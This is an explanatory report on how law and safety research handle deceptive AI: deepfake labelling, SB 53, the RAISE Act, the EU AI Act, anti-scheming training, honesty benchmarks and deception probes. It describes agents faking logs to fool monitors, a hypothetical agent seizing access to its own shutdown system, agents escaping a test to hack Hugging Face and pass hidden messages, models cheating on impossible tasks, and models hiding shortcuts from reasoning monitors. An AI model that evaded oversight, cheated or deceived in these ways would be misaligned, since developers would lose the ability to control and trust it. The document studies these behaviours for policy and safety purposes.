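A label can't warn people unless it appears. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September. They collected 10,722 public posts by searching for 20 keywords, 15 on risky subjects, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five on AI itself. Three of the researchers then used the European Commission's guidelines to decide which posts in a random sample of 500 were deepfakes, with at least two people judging each post.

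The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 sampled posts from the risky searches. Only 14 of these, or 33%, had a platform label. With so few posts, the true labelling rate for such searches could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The researchers counted content as artificial only when they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes they found had a median of 160,000 views where a count was available.

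The 33% doesn't measure how many people broke the law, because some posts were older than Article 50's labelling duty and private individuals don't have that duty at all. The Digital Services Act suggests labelling realistic fakes as one measure platforms can take, but doesn't strictly require it.

The researchers also ran a more controlled test. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down the street, which gave them 17 files because some tools offered only one format. Fifteen files contained machine-readable signs of their origin. They uploaded the files unaltered and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours:

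| Platform | Files uploaded | Files labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Total | 59 | 36 (61%) |

The researchers' posts should have been easy for the platforms to label, because nobody had tried to hide that they were AI-generated. Instagram and X labelled OpenAI's files, which carried several different marks, but TikTok and YouTube did not. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original marks were gone, though those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools can detect remained. A person who saves a video from one platform and reposts it on another may therefore remove its mark without knowing it had one.

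### What labels do to belief

A video can influence people even when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants were warned that the video was fake, but many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. Judges face much the same difficulty when they tell jurors to disregard something they have just heard.

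These experiments used footage of strangers, and a warning may have more effect when viewers already have a reason to doubt what they see. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies in which labels helped inform people or counter misinformation. But they also cite evidence that labels can make people doubt true claims that accompany AI-generated content, and can make unlabeled misleading content more believable.

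The audit's figures show that this last effect is a mistake. In the risky searches, 43 of 400 posts were deepfakes, or about 11%. Fourteen of those had labels. Among the 386 posts without labels, 29 were deepfakes, or about 7.5%. The absence of a label should therefore make a viewer only slightly more trusting. A viewer who takes it as proof that a video is real will be worse off than if platforms had no labels at all.

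### Why intent hardly matters to these rules

It makes sense for rules on marking synthetic images and removing intimate ones to leave out intent. A provider has to mark an image when its system generates it, before anyone can know whether the user will put it on a birthday card or in a forged news report. A platform with 48 hours to remove an intimate image can't first establish the poster's motives, and the person in the image needs it removed whatever those motives were.

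Intent matters more when the penalty is prison. Under the Take It Down Act, prosecutors must always prove that the defendant knowingly published the material. If the victim is a minor, they must also prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire. If the victim is an adult, they must prove either that the defendant intended to cause harm or that the publication caused it.

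Rules that don't depend on intent are easy to apply to people who are willing to obey them, but fraudsters are not. A fraudster who clones a director's voice needs the clerk who hears it to believe that the director is speaking, so a label would ruin his plan. Someone prepared to risk prison for fraud won't worry much about a fine for a missing label. He can also remove the watermark or use a model that doesn't add one. Even if the cloned voice carries a watermark, the clerk has no software on his phone to detect it.

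Marks are more useful against carelessness. If someone reposts an old parody believing it is news, a surviving mark could let the platform correct the mistake. Marks can also help honest people prove where their material came from. Gazis and colleagues point out that tools for recording origin show where something came from, not whether it looks fake. A newspaper could sign its photographs so that readers can check that a picture came from the newspaper, however good fakes become.

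A labelling duty might also help to punish deceivers, since a missing label is much easier to prove than an intention to defraud. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for imitating Biden's voice. But authorities still have to find the deceiver before they can fine him, and a mark that contains no information about the creator won't help them.

Marks don't help in judging whether a model is truthful. Suppose the agent that filled in the supplier form had found a genuine reference and summarised it. The summary would need a machine-readable mark, because the Commission counts AI-generated summaries as new content. The invented reference would need the same mark. If the office manager had made up a reference herself and used AI only to correct the spelling, that reference wouldn't need a mark, because spellchecking is standard editing. A client who read every mark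 correctly could still doubt the accurate summary and accept the reference the manager made up.

Telling people they are talking to an AI system helps a little more. If Clara knows that the school's assistant is a chatbot, she may check the refund policy before she pays 10,000 euros. But the assistant can comply with the disclosure rule and still invent the policy.

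## How the law deals with deceptive AI models

Laws aimed at deceptive models put duties on developers, because a court can't order a model to be honest. A developer has to test the model, plan safeguards and publish some of its findings before release, and report serious incidents afterwards. Most of these rules cover only very powerful models and very large harms, so they would not have helped the client who approved the supplier form with the invented reference.

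### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply to everyone who trains such a model, but the heavier ones apply only to large developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

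A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

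The law lets companies decide what their safeguards contain. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for legislators, calls this a "very light-touch approach". To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers had dropped mandatory independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the general approach, arguing that the companies have much of the expertise and that lawmakers need evidence before they can write better rules.

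SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule about deceptive models has no such defence, and it is hard to imagine how one would work.

### The deception clause

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three involve death, injury or other actual harm, but the fourth, deception, does not require harm. It covers only cases where a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

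The law doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or mention the model's beliefs. It also doesn't require that the model acted without instructions, so the clause can cover a person's use of AI to deceive as well as deception that nobody asked for. For example, if a corrupt employee told an agent to falsify a security log, the agent would still be using a deceptive technique against the developer.

The clause covers only deception against the developer, not lies to customers or strangers. It therefore doesn't cover the false reference on the supplier form or the invented reviewer in the July 2026 incident at AISI.

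**To subvert controls or monitoring.** A model that flatters an engineer about his code may deceive the developer's staff, but it does not subvert the controls. The word "to" also raises the question of purpose again. A model that falsifies its log meets this part of the clause, but one that garbles its log by accident does not, even though the monitor loses the same information.

Companies don't have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Without this exception, a company that tested its models for deception would have to report its own successful experiments, which would give it a reason to run fewer of them. The exception doesn't cover a model that fakes its log during a test of its hacking skills, because that test wasn't designed to see whether the model would deceive its developer.

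The most demanding requirement is that the deception show a **materially increased catastrophic risk**. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out certain attacks or crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The deception must show that such an incident has become materially more likely, but it doesn't have to cause one. The developer judges this first, since it has the evidence.

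A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual summary without names.

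### Applying the clause to an invented incident

Suppose a developer uses its newest frontier model as an agent to maintain its servers. A monitor reads a log of the agent's commands and blocks any that would give the agent new powers. The agent writes a second log full of harmless commands, makes the monitor read that one instead, and gives itself access to the system that can shut it down. An engineer discovers this on Monday 1 March 2027.

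During ordinary work, the agent deceived its developer to defeat the monitoring. The remaining question is whether the incident shows a catastrophic risk. The agent has shown that it can hide its actions and interfere with its own off switch, though the developer might argue that it was only trying to finish the maintenance sooner, or at least that it did nothing else with its new access. The case for reporting would be strong if the model could also attack a power grid, but the same deception might not qualify if the model could do little beyond server maintenance. If the clause applies, the report is due by 16 March.

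Small changes to the story alter the answer:

| Change to the incident | Does the deception clause apply? |
|---|---|
| The agent switches the monitor off openly | No, because it deceives nobody |
| The agent fakes a log to mislead a customer about a failed job | No, because the customer isn't the developer |
| Engineers set the monitor up as bait, to see whether the agent would fool it | No, because they designed the test to elicit this |
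| The agent does the same thing during a test of its hacking skills | Yes, if it shows enough added risk |
| An employee secretly tells the agent to fake the log | Probably, if it shows enough added risk |

In the first case, the developer might still have to report a loss of control, but only if somebody died or suffered physical injury.

### The Hugging Face hack

California soon had a real case to consider, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack to try to steal the answers to the test.

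At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This makes sense for the three kinds of incident that require harm, since there is no sign that the hack injured anyone or did a billion dollars of damage. It is less clear for the deception clause, because of the faked logs. OpenAI could argue that the agents had not aimed the logs at its monitoring, or that the logs showed no material increase in catastrophic risk. It could also argue that the hack happened during a test, but this argument would be weaker because the test was for hacking, not for deceiving OpenAI.

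The office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, since too many trivial reports would hide the serious ones. But if hundreds of agents can attack another company and fake their logs without triggering a report, the threshold seems too high for a law meant to gather evidence about emerging risks.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, but after the hack the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Newsom told state agencies to draft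 new safety rules, including the "kill switch" he had once vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The next steps towards mandatory standards followed in November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

### Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

SB 53's list of attacks and crimes includes cyberattacks and any conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting someone's property by lying to them. The comparison with a human lets the law describe fraud by a model without first identifying a person to charge. It only helps determine which risks developers must assess and which incidents they must report, and doesn't make anybody guilty.

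Fraud is awkward to apply to an AI agent because it depends on what the person knew and intended. Suppose an AI agent sells bonds to 10,000 investors for $120,000 each, telling them all that an auditor has approved the accounts, and they lose all $1.2 billion. The agent might have read the auditor's refusal that morning, or it might have relied on a forged approval that somebody put in its files. Although the investors hear the same claim in both cases, a human seller would be guilty of fraud in the first but innocent in the second, because the forgery deceived the seller too.

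If "conduct" means only what the agent said and did to the investors, these versions are the same under the law. If it also includes a guilty mind, someone has to decide whether the agent had one. On the most sensible reading, the test is whether a jury would infer that a person who had the same information and did the same things meant to defraud.

The requirement that the agent had no meaningful human oversight doesn't match the distinction between AI used to deceive and AI that deceives. If a swindler ran the bond sale and checked the agent's messages, his fraud would fall outside this part of the list. If he ordered the same fraud but left the agent unsupervised, it could fall inside, even though he intended the deception in both cases. Prosecutors could use ordinary fraud law against him either way.

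### New York's shorter deadline

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York's original wording came closer to covering a system that deceives people without being told to. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a reportable incident could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A lie to an outsider could have qualified. The amended definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* repeat California's deception clause word for word, so New York's clause also leaves out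 lies to anyone but the developer.

New York's reporting deadline is much stricter than California's. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. In the invented incident, if the engineer's discovery was enough to support that belief, the report would be due in New York by Thursday 4 March, 12 days before California's deadline. A company also couldn't delay the report while it investigated further to be certain. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's, and the reports are also exempt from public disclosure.

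On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and large developers must register with the state by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

### Two places for deception in the EU's code

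The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

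The code's chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Deception comes up under the last two.

Harmful manipulation is the risk that somebody could use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The risk has to be systemic, so a campaign that used a model to send every voter a different lie would count, but the fraudster who telephoned one accounts clerk probably would not.

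Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Under this risk, the code treats deception as something the model itself might do, alongside resisting changes to its goals or seeking power. The agent with the second log is an example, even if it never deceived a member of the public.

The code also separates a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). It lists the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive as a capability, and a tendency to use abilities in such harmful ways as a propensity. It lists the tendency to hallucinate as a separate propensity, so it doesn't treat every false answer as deception.

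Suppose one model writes convincing lies whenever a user asks but never lies on its own initiative. Another refuses every request for a lie but falsifies its log in one task out of 200. The first is much more useful to a propagandist, and the developer could reduce the danger by blocking requests for lies. The second is more dangerous to leave in charge of servers. If it performs 10,000 tasks a day, it will falsify about 50 logs, and a filter on users' requests won't stop it. A developer that measured only how well each model could lie would miss this difference.

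For misuse, capability matters most because the person supplies the motive. For loss of control, a developer needs to know both whether a model is inclined to deceive and how well it can, since a model inclined to deceive is less dangerous if it is bad at it. The code therefore calls for safeguards against models that deceive their evaluators, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. SB 53's framework duty is less clear. It requires thresholds based on capabilities, but it also requires large developers to address models that get around oversight.

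The code's reporting deadlines depend mainly on the harm. A developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement, and a death within ten. The code covers a hack more directly than SB 53 does, but an agent that only lied to its monitor might not have caused a serious incident.

### "Purposefully" deceptive techniques

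Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some deceptive AI systems outright, however powerful the underlying model is. It has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For deception, the ban has four parts:

1. An AI system deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Their "objective, or the effect", is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
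3. This causes somebody to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers putting such a system on the market as well as using it. It easily applies to a fraudster who runs a fake investment service with a cloned celebrity's voice, because he deceives people on purpose and they lose their savings. It is harder to apply to a company whose AI sales agent has learned in training that lying about risk makes customers invest.

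"Purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to deceive, but "or the effect" suggests that intent isn't required. One way to reconcile them is to say that a person must choose the deceptive technique but need not aim at its effect on behaviour. On that reading, the company with the sales agent isn't liable if it didn't know about the lies.

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, first issued in February 2025, describe deceptive techniques broadly, as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. They also explain that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from training by reward, without anyone intending it to. The AI Act's preamble says that a provider or deployer need not intend to cause significant harm, which is a narrower point because someone can intend to deceive without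 intending harm.

The Commission's view closes an obvious loophole, but if any false statement with a harmful effect were enough, "purposefully" would add little. The word is better read as requiring that the system use the falsehood because it influences people. That would exclude a chatbot that invents a figure by guessing, but include one that understates the risk mainly when talking to hesitant customers. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union will ultimately decide what "purposefully" means.

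Failed deceptions are also hard to fit into Article 5(1)(a). The maintainer in the July incident refused the malicious code, so the agent's lies did not cause him to accept it. SB 53's deception clause, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to act on the lie.

Under the guidelines, preventing both kinds of deception is part of one duty, which applies without anyone first having to decide which kind is involved. Providers should not put a system on the market if it is reasonably likely that the system will behave in a prohibited way or that people will directly use it in one. They should build in safeguards against both, as far as the harm is foreseeable and the measures are feasible and proportionate. The precautions differ between the two. For a voice-cloning service, this might mean checking that the speaker has consented. For the sales agent, it would mean testing whether it lies to close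 a deal and retraining it if it does.

Under the guidelines, an unlabelled deepfake can also be a deceptive technique. It breaks Article 5 only if it also distorts somebody's decision and is likely to cause significant harm, so failing to label it under Article 50 isn't enough. A company that used an unlabelled deepfake of a famous doctor to persuade patients to give up their medicine could break both articles.

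### Whether the law reaches into the laboratory

Some of the clearest evidence of deceptive behaviour comes from tests, and the AI Act exempts some research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes the exemption for scientific research from the one for research aimed at a product. The first covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a commercial model would rarely qualify. The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing "in real world conditions".

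These limits matter for the first big enforcement cases. After the Hugging Face hack, The Next Web quoted Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, as complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. On 2 August 2026, days after the first disclosure, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model developers (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

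The Commission's AI Office sent the two companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The security part covers whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

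Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts both incidents beyond the Act, because the agents escaped during tests. The exemption covers testing before a model is placed on the market, so the argument is strongest for a model that had never been on the market. A developer that was testing a model it already sold can't rely on that wording. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape onto the live internet doesn't fit that category well, because the Act defines such testing as a planned exercise to gather data.

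The Commission could also argue that the incidents were a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to people familiar with its plans who spoke to Bloomberg, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A developer that wants to sell a powerful model has to assess its systemic risks, mostly before the sale. It would be strange if a company could ignore evidence that its model fakes logs merely because the evidence came from a laboratory. Still, a duty to consider test results when releasing a model is different from a duty to run the tests safely. If the lawyers are right, the Act may do little to regulate how safely companies run tests, and even less when they never release the model. SB 53 expressly covers internal use, but the Hugging Face hack did not meet its reporting threshold.

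As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources expected the investigations to open as early as December, but the decision could slip to January. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The investigations would focus more on hacking and containment than on lying. They could still affect how developers deal with deception, because a company that has to show that its monitoring works will also have to show that its models can't fool the monitor.

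## How safety research deals with the two problems

Safety researchers call it misalignment when a model deceives without being asked, and misuse when a person uses a model to deceive. They have mostly built separate tests and safeguards for the two problems. To learn whether a model fakes logs, a developer has to find out what it does when nobody has asked it to lie. Stopping a fraudster is a different task, because the model lies at his request.

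### Who the adversary is

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. It groups risks by which party, if any, has bad intent, because each group needs different safeguards. In misuse, the adversary is a user who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Two other groups have no adversary. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realising it, and structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

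The fraudster with the cloned voice is a clear case of misuse. The agent that invented a reference for the supplier form is either misaligned or mistaken, depending on what it knew. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. A harm counts as misalignment if it comes from something in the model or its training that the designers would not endorse and that the model could in principle predict. It counts as a mistake if it depends on outside facts that the system didn't have. Their example is a system that tells a joke about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

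By this standard the invented reference is probably misalignment, since the agent wasn't missing any fact that would have made the reference true. That holds even if the agent was only guessing, because rewarding confident guesses is a flaw in the training. The definition therefore covers more than deception, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and it can be applied without settling whether the agent intended anything.

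Both definitions compare what happened with what the developer wanted, so they leave out cases where the developer wants the wrong thing. Suppose a company knowingly keeps rewarding its chatbot's flattery. No user is misusing the chatbot, and the chatbot isn't acting against the company's intent. It isn't a structural risk either, since the company could fix the problem alone. Shah and colleagues say their groups are not exhaustive, but this gap is a problem for anyone who thinks talk of deceptive AI puts too little blame on companies.

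The groups can also overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. In that case, Shah and colleagues would apply the safeguards for both problems.

The split also shapes how companies report on their models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation under misuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks, and assesses cheating and overreach in a separate part on loss of control.

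### Sorting risks by cause

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies each risk by what caused it (a human, an AI system or "other"), whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. By March 2026, the database, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications.

They attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Another 21% arose from people and AI together or had no clear cause. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and the rest were unclear. These figures reflect which risks people chose to list, not how often each kind of harm happens.

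A risk is "intentional" here if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so an AI system can cause harm intentionally without having a conscious purpose. The cloned voice would count as human and intentional. The invented reference would count as AI, and as intentional only if a false reference was an expected result of trying to get the form approved, which is close to saying that the falsehood served the task.

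Slattery and colleagues admit that labeling a cause as either human or AI simplifies cases where both contribute. A coder could reasonably choose any of the three options for flattery.

*Astra* (2026), a smaller classification, names the entity responsible for each risk. It lists the end user when somebody makes a deepfake and "the AI System" when a failure is intrinsic to the design. But a system doesn't design itself, so this coding assigns responsibility for a design fault to the product instead of the company that made it. Coding risks by cause is useful for choosing a safeguard, but it's a poor way to decide whom to blame.

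### Safeguards against a deceitful user

To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues propose keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. The developer first tests whether the model has such a capability and adds safeguards only if it does. The developer's own testers then try to misuse the safeguarded model.

The most familiar safeguard is training a model to refuse harmful requests. Many developers also add classifiers, separate programs that check the user's messages and the model's answers. Testers measure how many harmful requests still succeed and how many harmless ones the system refuses. Anthropic reported in 2025 that adding classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to bypass one model's refusals from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

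Those classifiers protected mainly against requests about chemical and biological weapons, which are easier to recognise than fraud. A request for an email in which a director asks for an urgent payment could come from a fraudster, a novelist, a company training its staff or the director himself. A model that refused to write the email to avoid helping the fraudster would annoy the other three.

If refusal fails, the company can close the user's account. It finds accounts to close by looking for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one customer writing love letters to dozens of strangers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules since February 2024. That figure doesn't include the networks it missed. Closing accounts also doesn't help when people run a model on their own computers. *Misalignment or misuse?*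 (2025) calls publicly releasing a model's weights the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because it defeats most of the safeguards a developer could add.

Provenance marks and detectors work after the content exists. A mark helps only if it survives and somebody checks it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms often fail to label marked files. A detector is a program that looks for traces of AI in the picture or sound itself, so it doesn't need a mark. Researchers measure how well it separates real material from fake.

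Deepfake detectors have scored misleadingly well in laboratory tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open detectors on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of telling real from fake, the detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in earlier tests. Researchers train detectors on the fakes available at the time, but fraudsters can use newer ones.

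### Training a model to be honest

For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. The first is to train the model not to pursue aims its developer would reject. The second is to limit the damage if that fails, by restricting the model's access and having someone check its work, as a company might do with an employee it doesn't trust.

The best-known attempt to train deception away is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. It studied "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a stand-in for scheming, which is harder to observe. The researchers wrote a short set of principles, the first of which prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the principles before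 acting.

To see whether what the models had learned carried over to new situations, the researchers tested them on 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert action fell after training from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt the models, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use.

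The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues varied the models' awareness of being tested and found that raising it reduced covert actions, while lowering it increased them. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. The drop in covert actions is so large that the training probably did something useful, but nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain in a setting the model took to be real.

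In an experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research (Hubinger, 2025), a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempted sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer that tested only its chat answers would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

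### Telling a lie from an error

Before training a model to be honest, a developer needs a measure of honesty that doesn't simply reward knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built one for *The MASK Benchmark*. As in other honesty tests, they ask the model each question once neutrally and once under pressure to lie, but they also compare both answers with the truth.

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to act as an airline's press officer, and a journalist asks whether the airline has ever lost a passenger's dog. The airline lost one last year.

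| What the model says when asked neutrally | What it tells the journalist | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lost a dog | It lost a dog | Yes | Yes |
| It lost a dog | It has never lost one | Yes | No |
| It has never lost one | It has never lost one | No | Yes |

A test that checked only the statement to the journalist would treat the second and third models alike, though one lied and the other was ignorant.

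Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that most leading models of early 2025 readily lied under pressure. Those models are now old, but the method is still useful. Its main weakness, which Smith and colleagues found, is that a model's belief may change with the setting.

It is less clear which of the two problems the benchmark measures. The pressure to lie usually comes from the prompt, so a model that lies for the airline is serving whoever wrote the prompt, much as the furniture shop's assistant served the shop when it denied being an AI. A poor score therefore mainly shows that a model will lie for someone, and is weaker evidence that it would invent a reference for a manager who wanted an honest form.

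### Testing what a model tends to do

A propensity test puts a model in a position where it could misbehave and counts how often it does. One neat design uses tasks with no honest solution, so that a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for two kinds of impossible task, with and without an instruction not to cheat:

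| Task and model | Cheated without the instruction | Cheated with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer, Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling Mythos Preview not to cheat cut its rate of cheating by almost half on coding tasks and by more than two thirds on computer use tasks. The same instruction seems to have had little effect on the older Opus 4.6, whose rate on computer use tasks went up, perhaps by chance.

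The lower cheating rates that Cawley reported for the newest models also come from tests of tendency. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which covers 25 scenarios, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Differences that large are hard to explain by capability alone. But a low rate could also mean that a model is better at recognising a test.

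### Reading a model's internal states

A third approach is to look inside the model while it answers. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every word it processes. Researchers record these activations while the model gives honest and deceptive answers, then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that distinguishes the two.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to detect deception in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They set the probe to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat answers. It caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests, but they judged it inadequate as a robust defence.

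Even such good figures aren't good enough when deception is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches at least 95 of them. It also flags about 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so more than nine in ten alarms are false, and somebody has to check every alarm. The probe may also have learned to recognise something that merely accompanies deception, such as playing a dishonest character.

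### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to make deception easier to catch. If a model writes in its reasoning that it is about to cheat, a developer could penalise it for writing that. Google examined the effects of such a penalty in a small training run, where a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any model that Google released.

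Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's report. During training, terms related to hacking, meaning this kind of shortcut, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, shortcuts were still mentioned about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

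If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned would have grown from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving, because the shortcuts mentioned there would have fallen from about 89 to about 80.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Shah and colleagues (2025) had warned that training a model on a monitor's verdicts may teach the model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. A monitor is more trustworthy if the developer uses it only to find problems.

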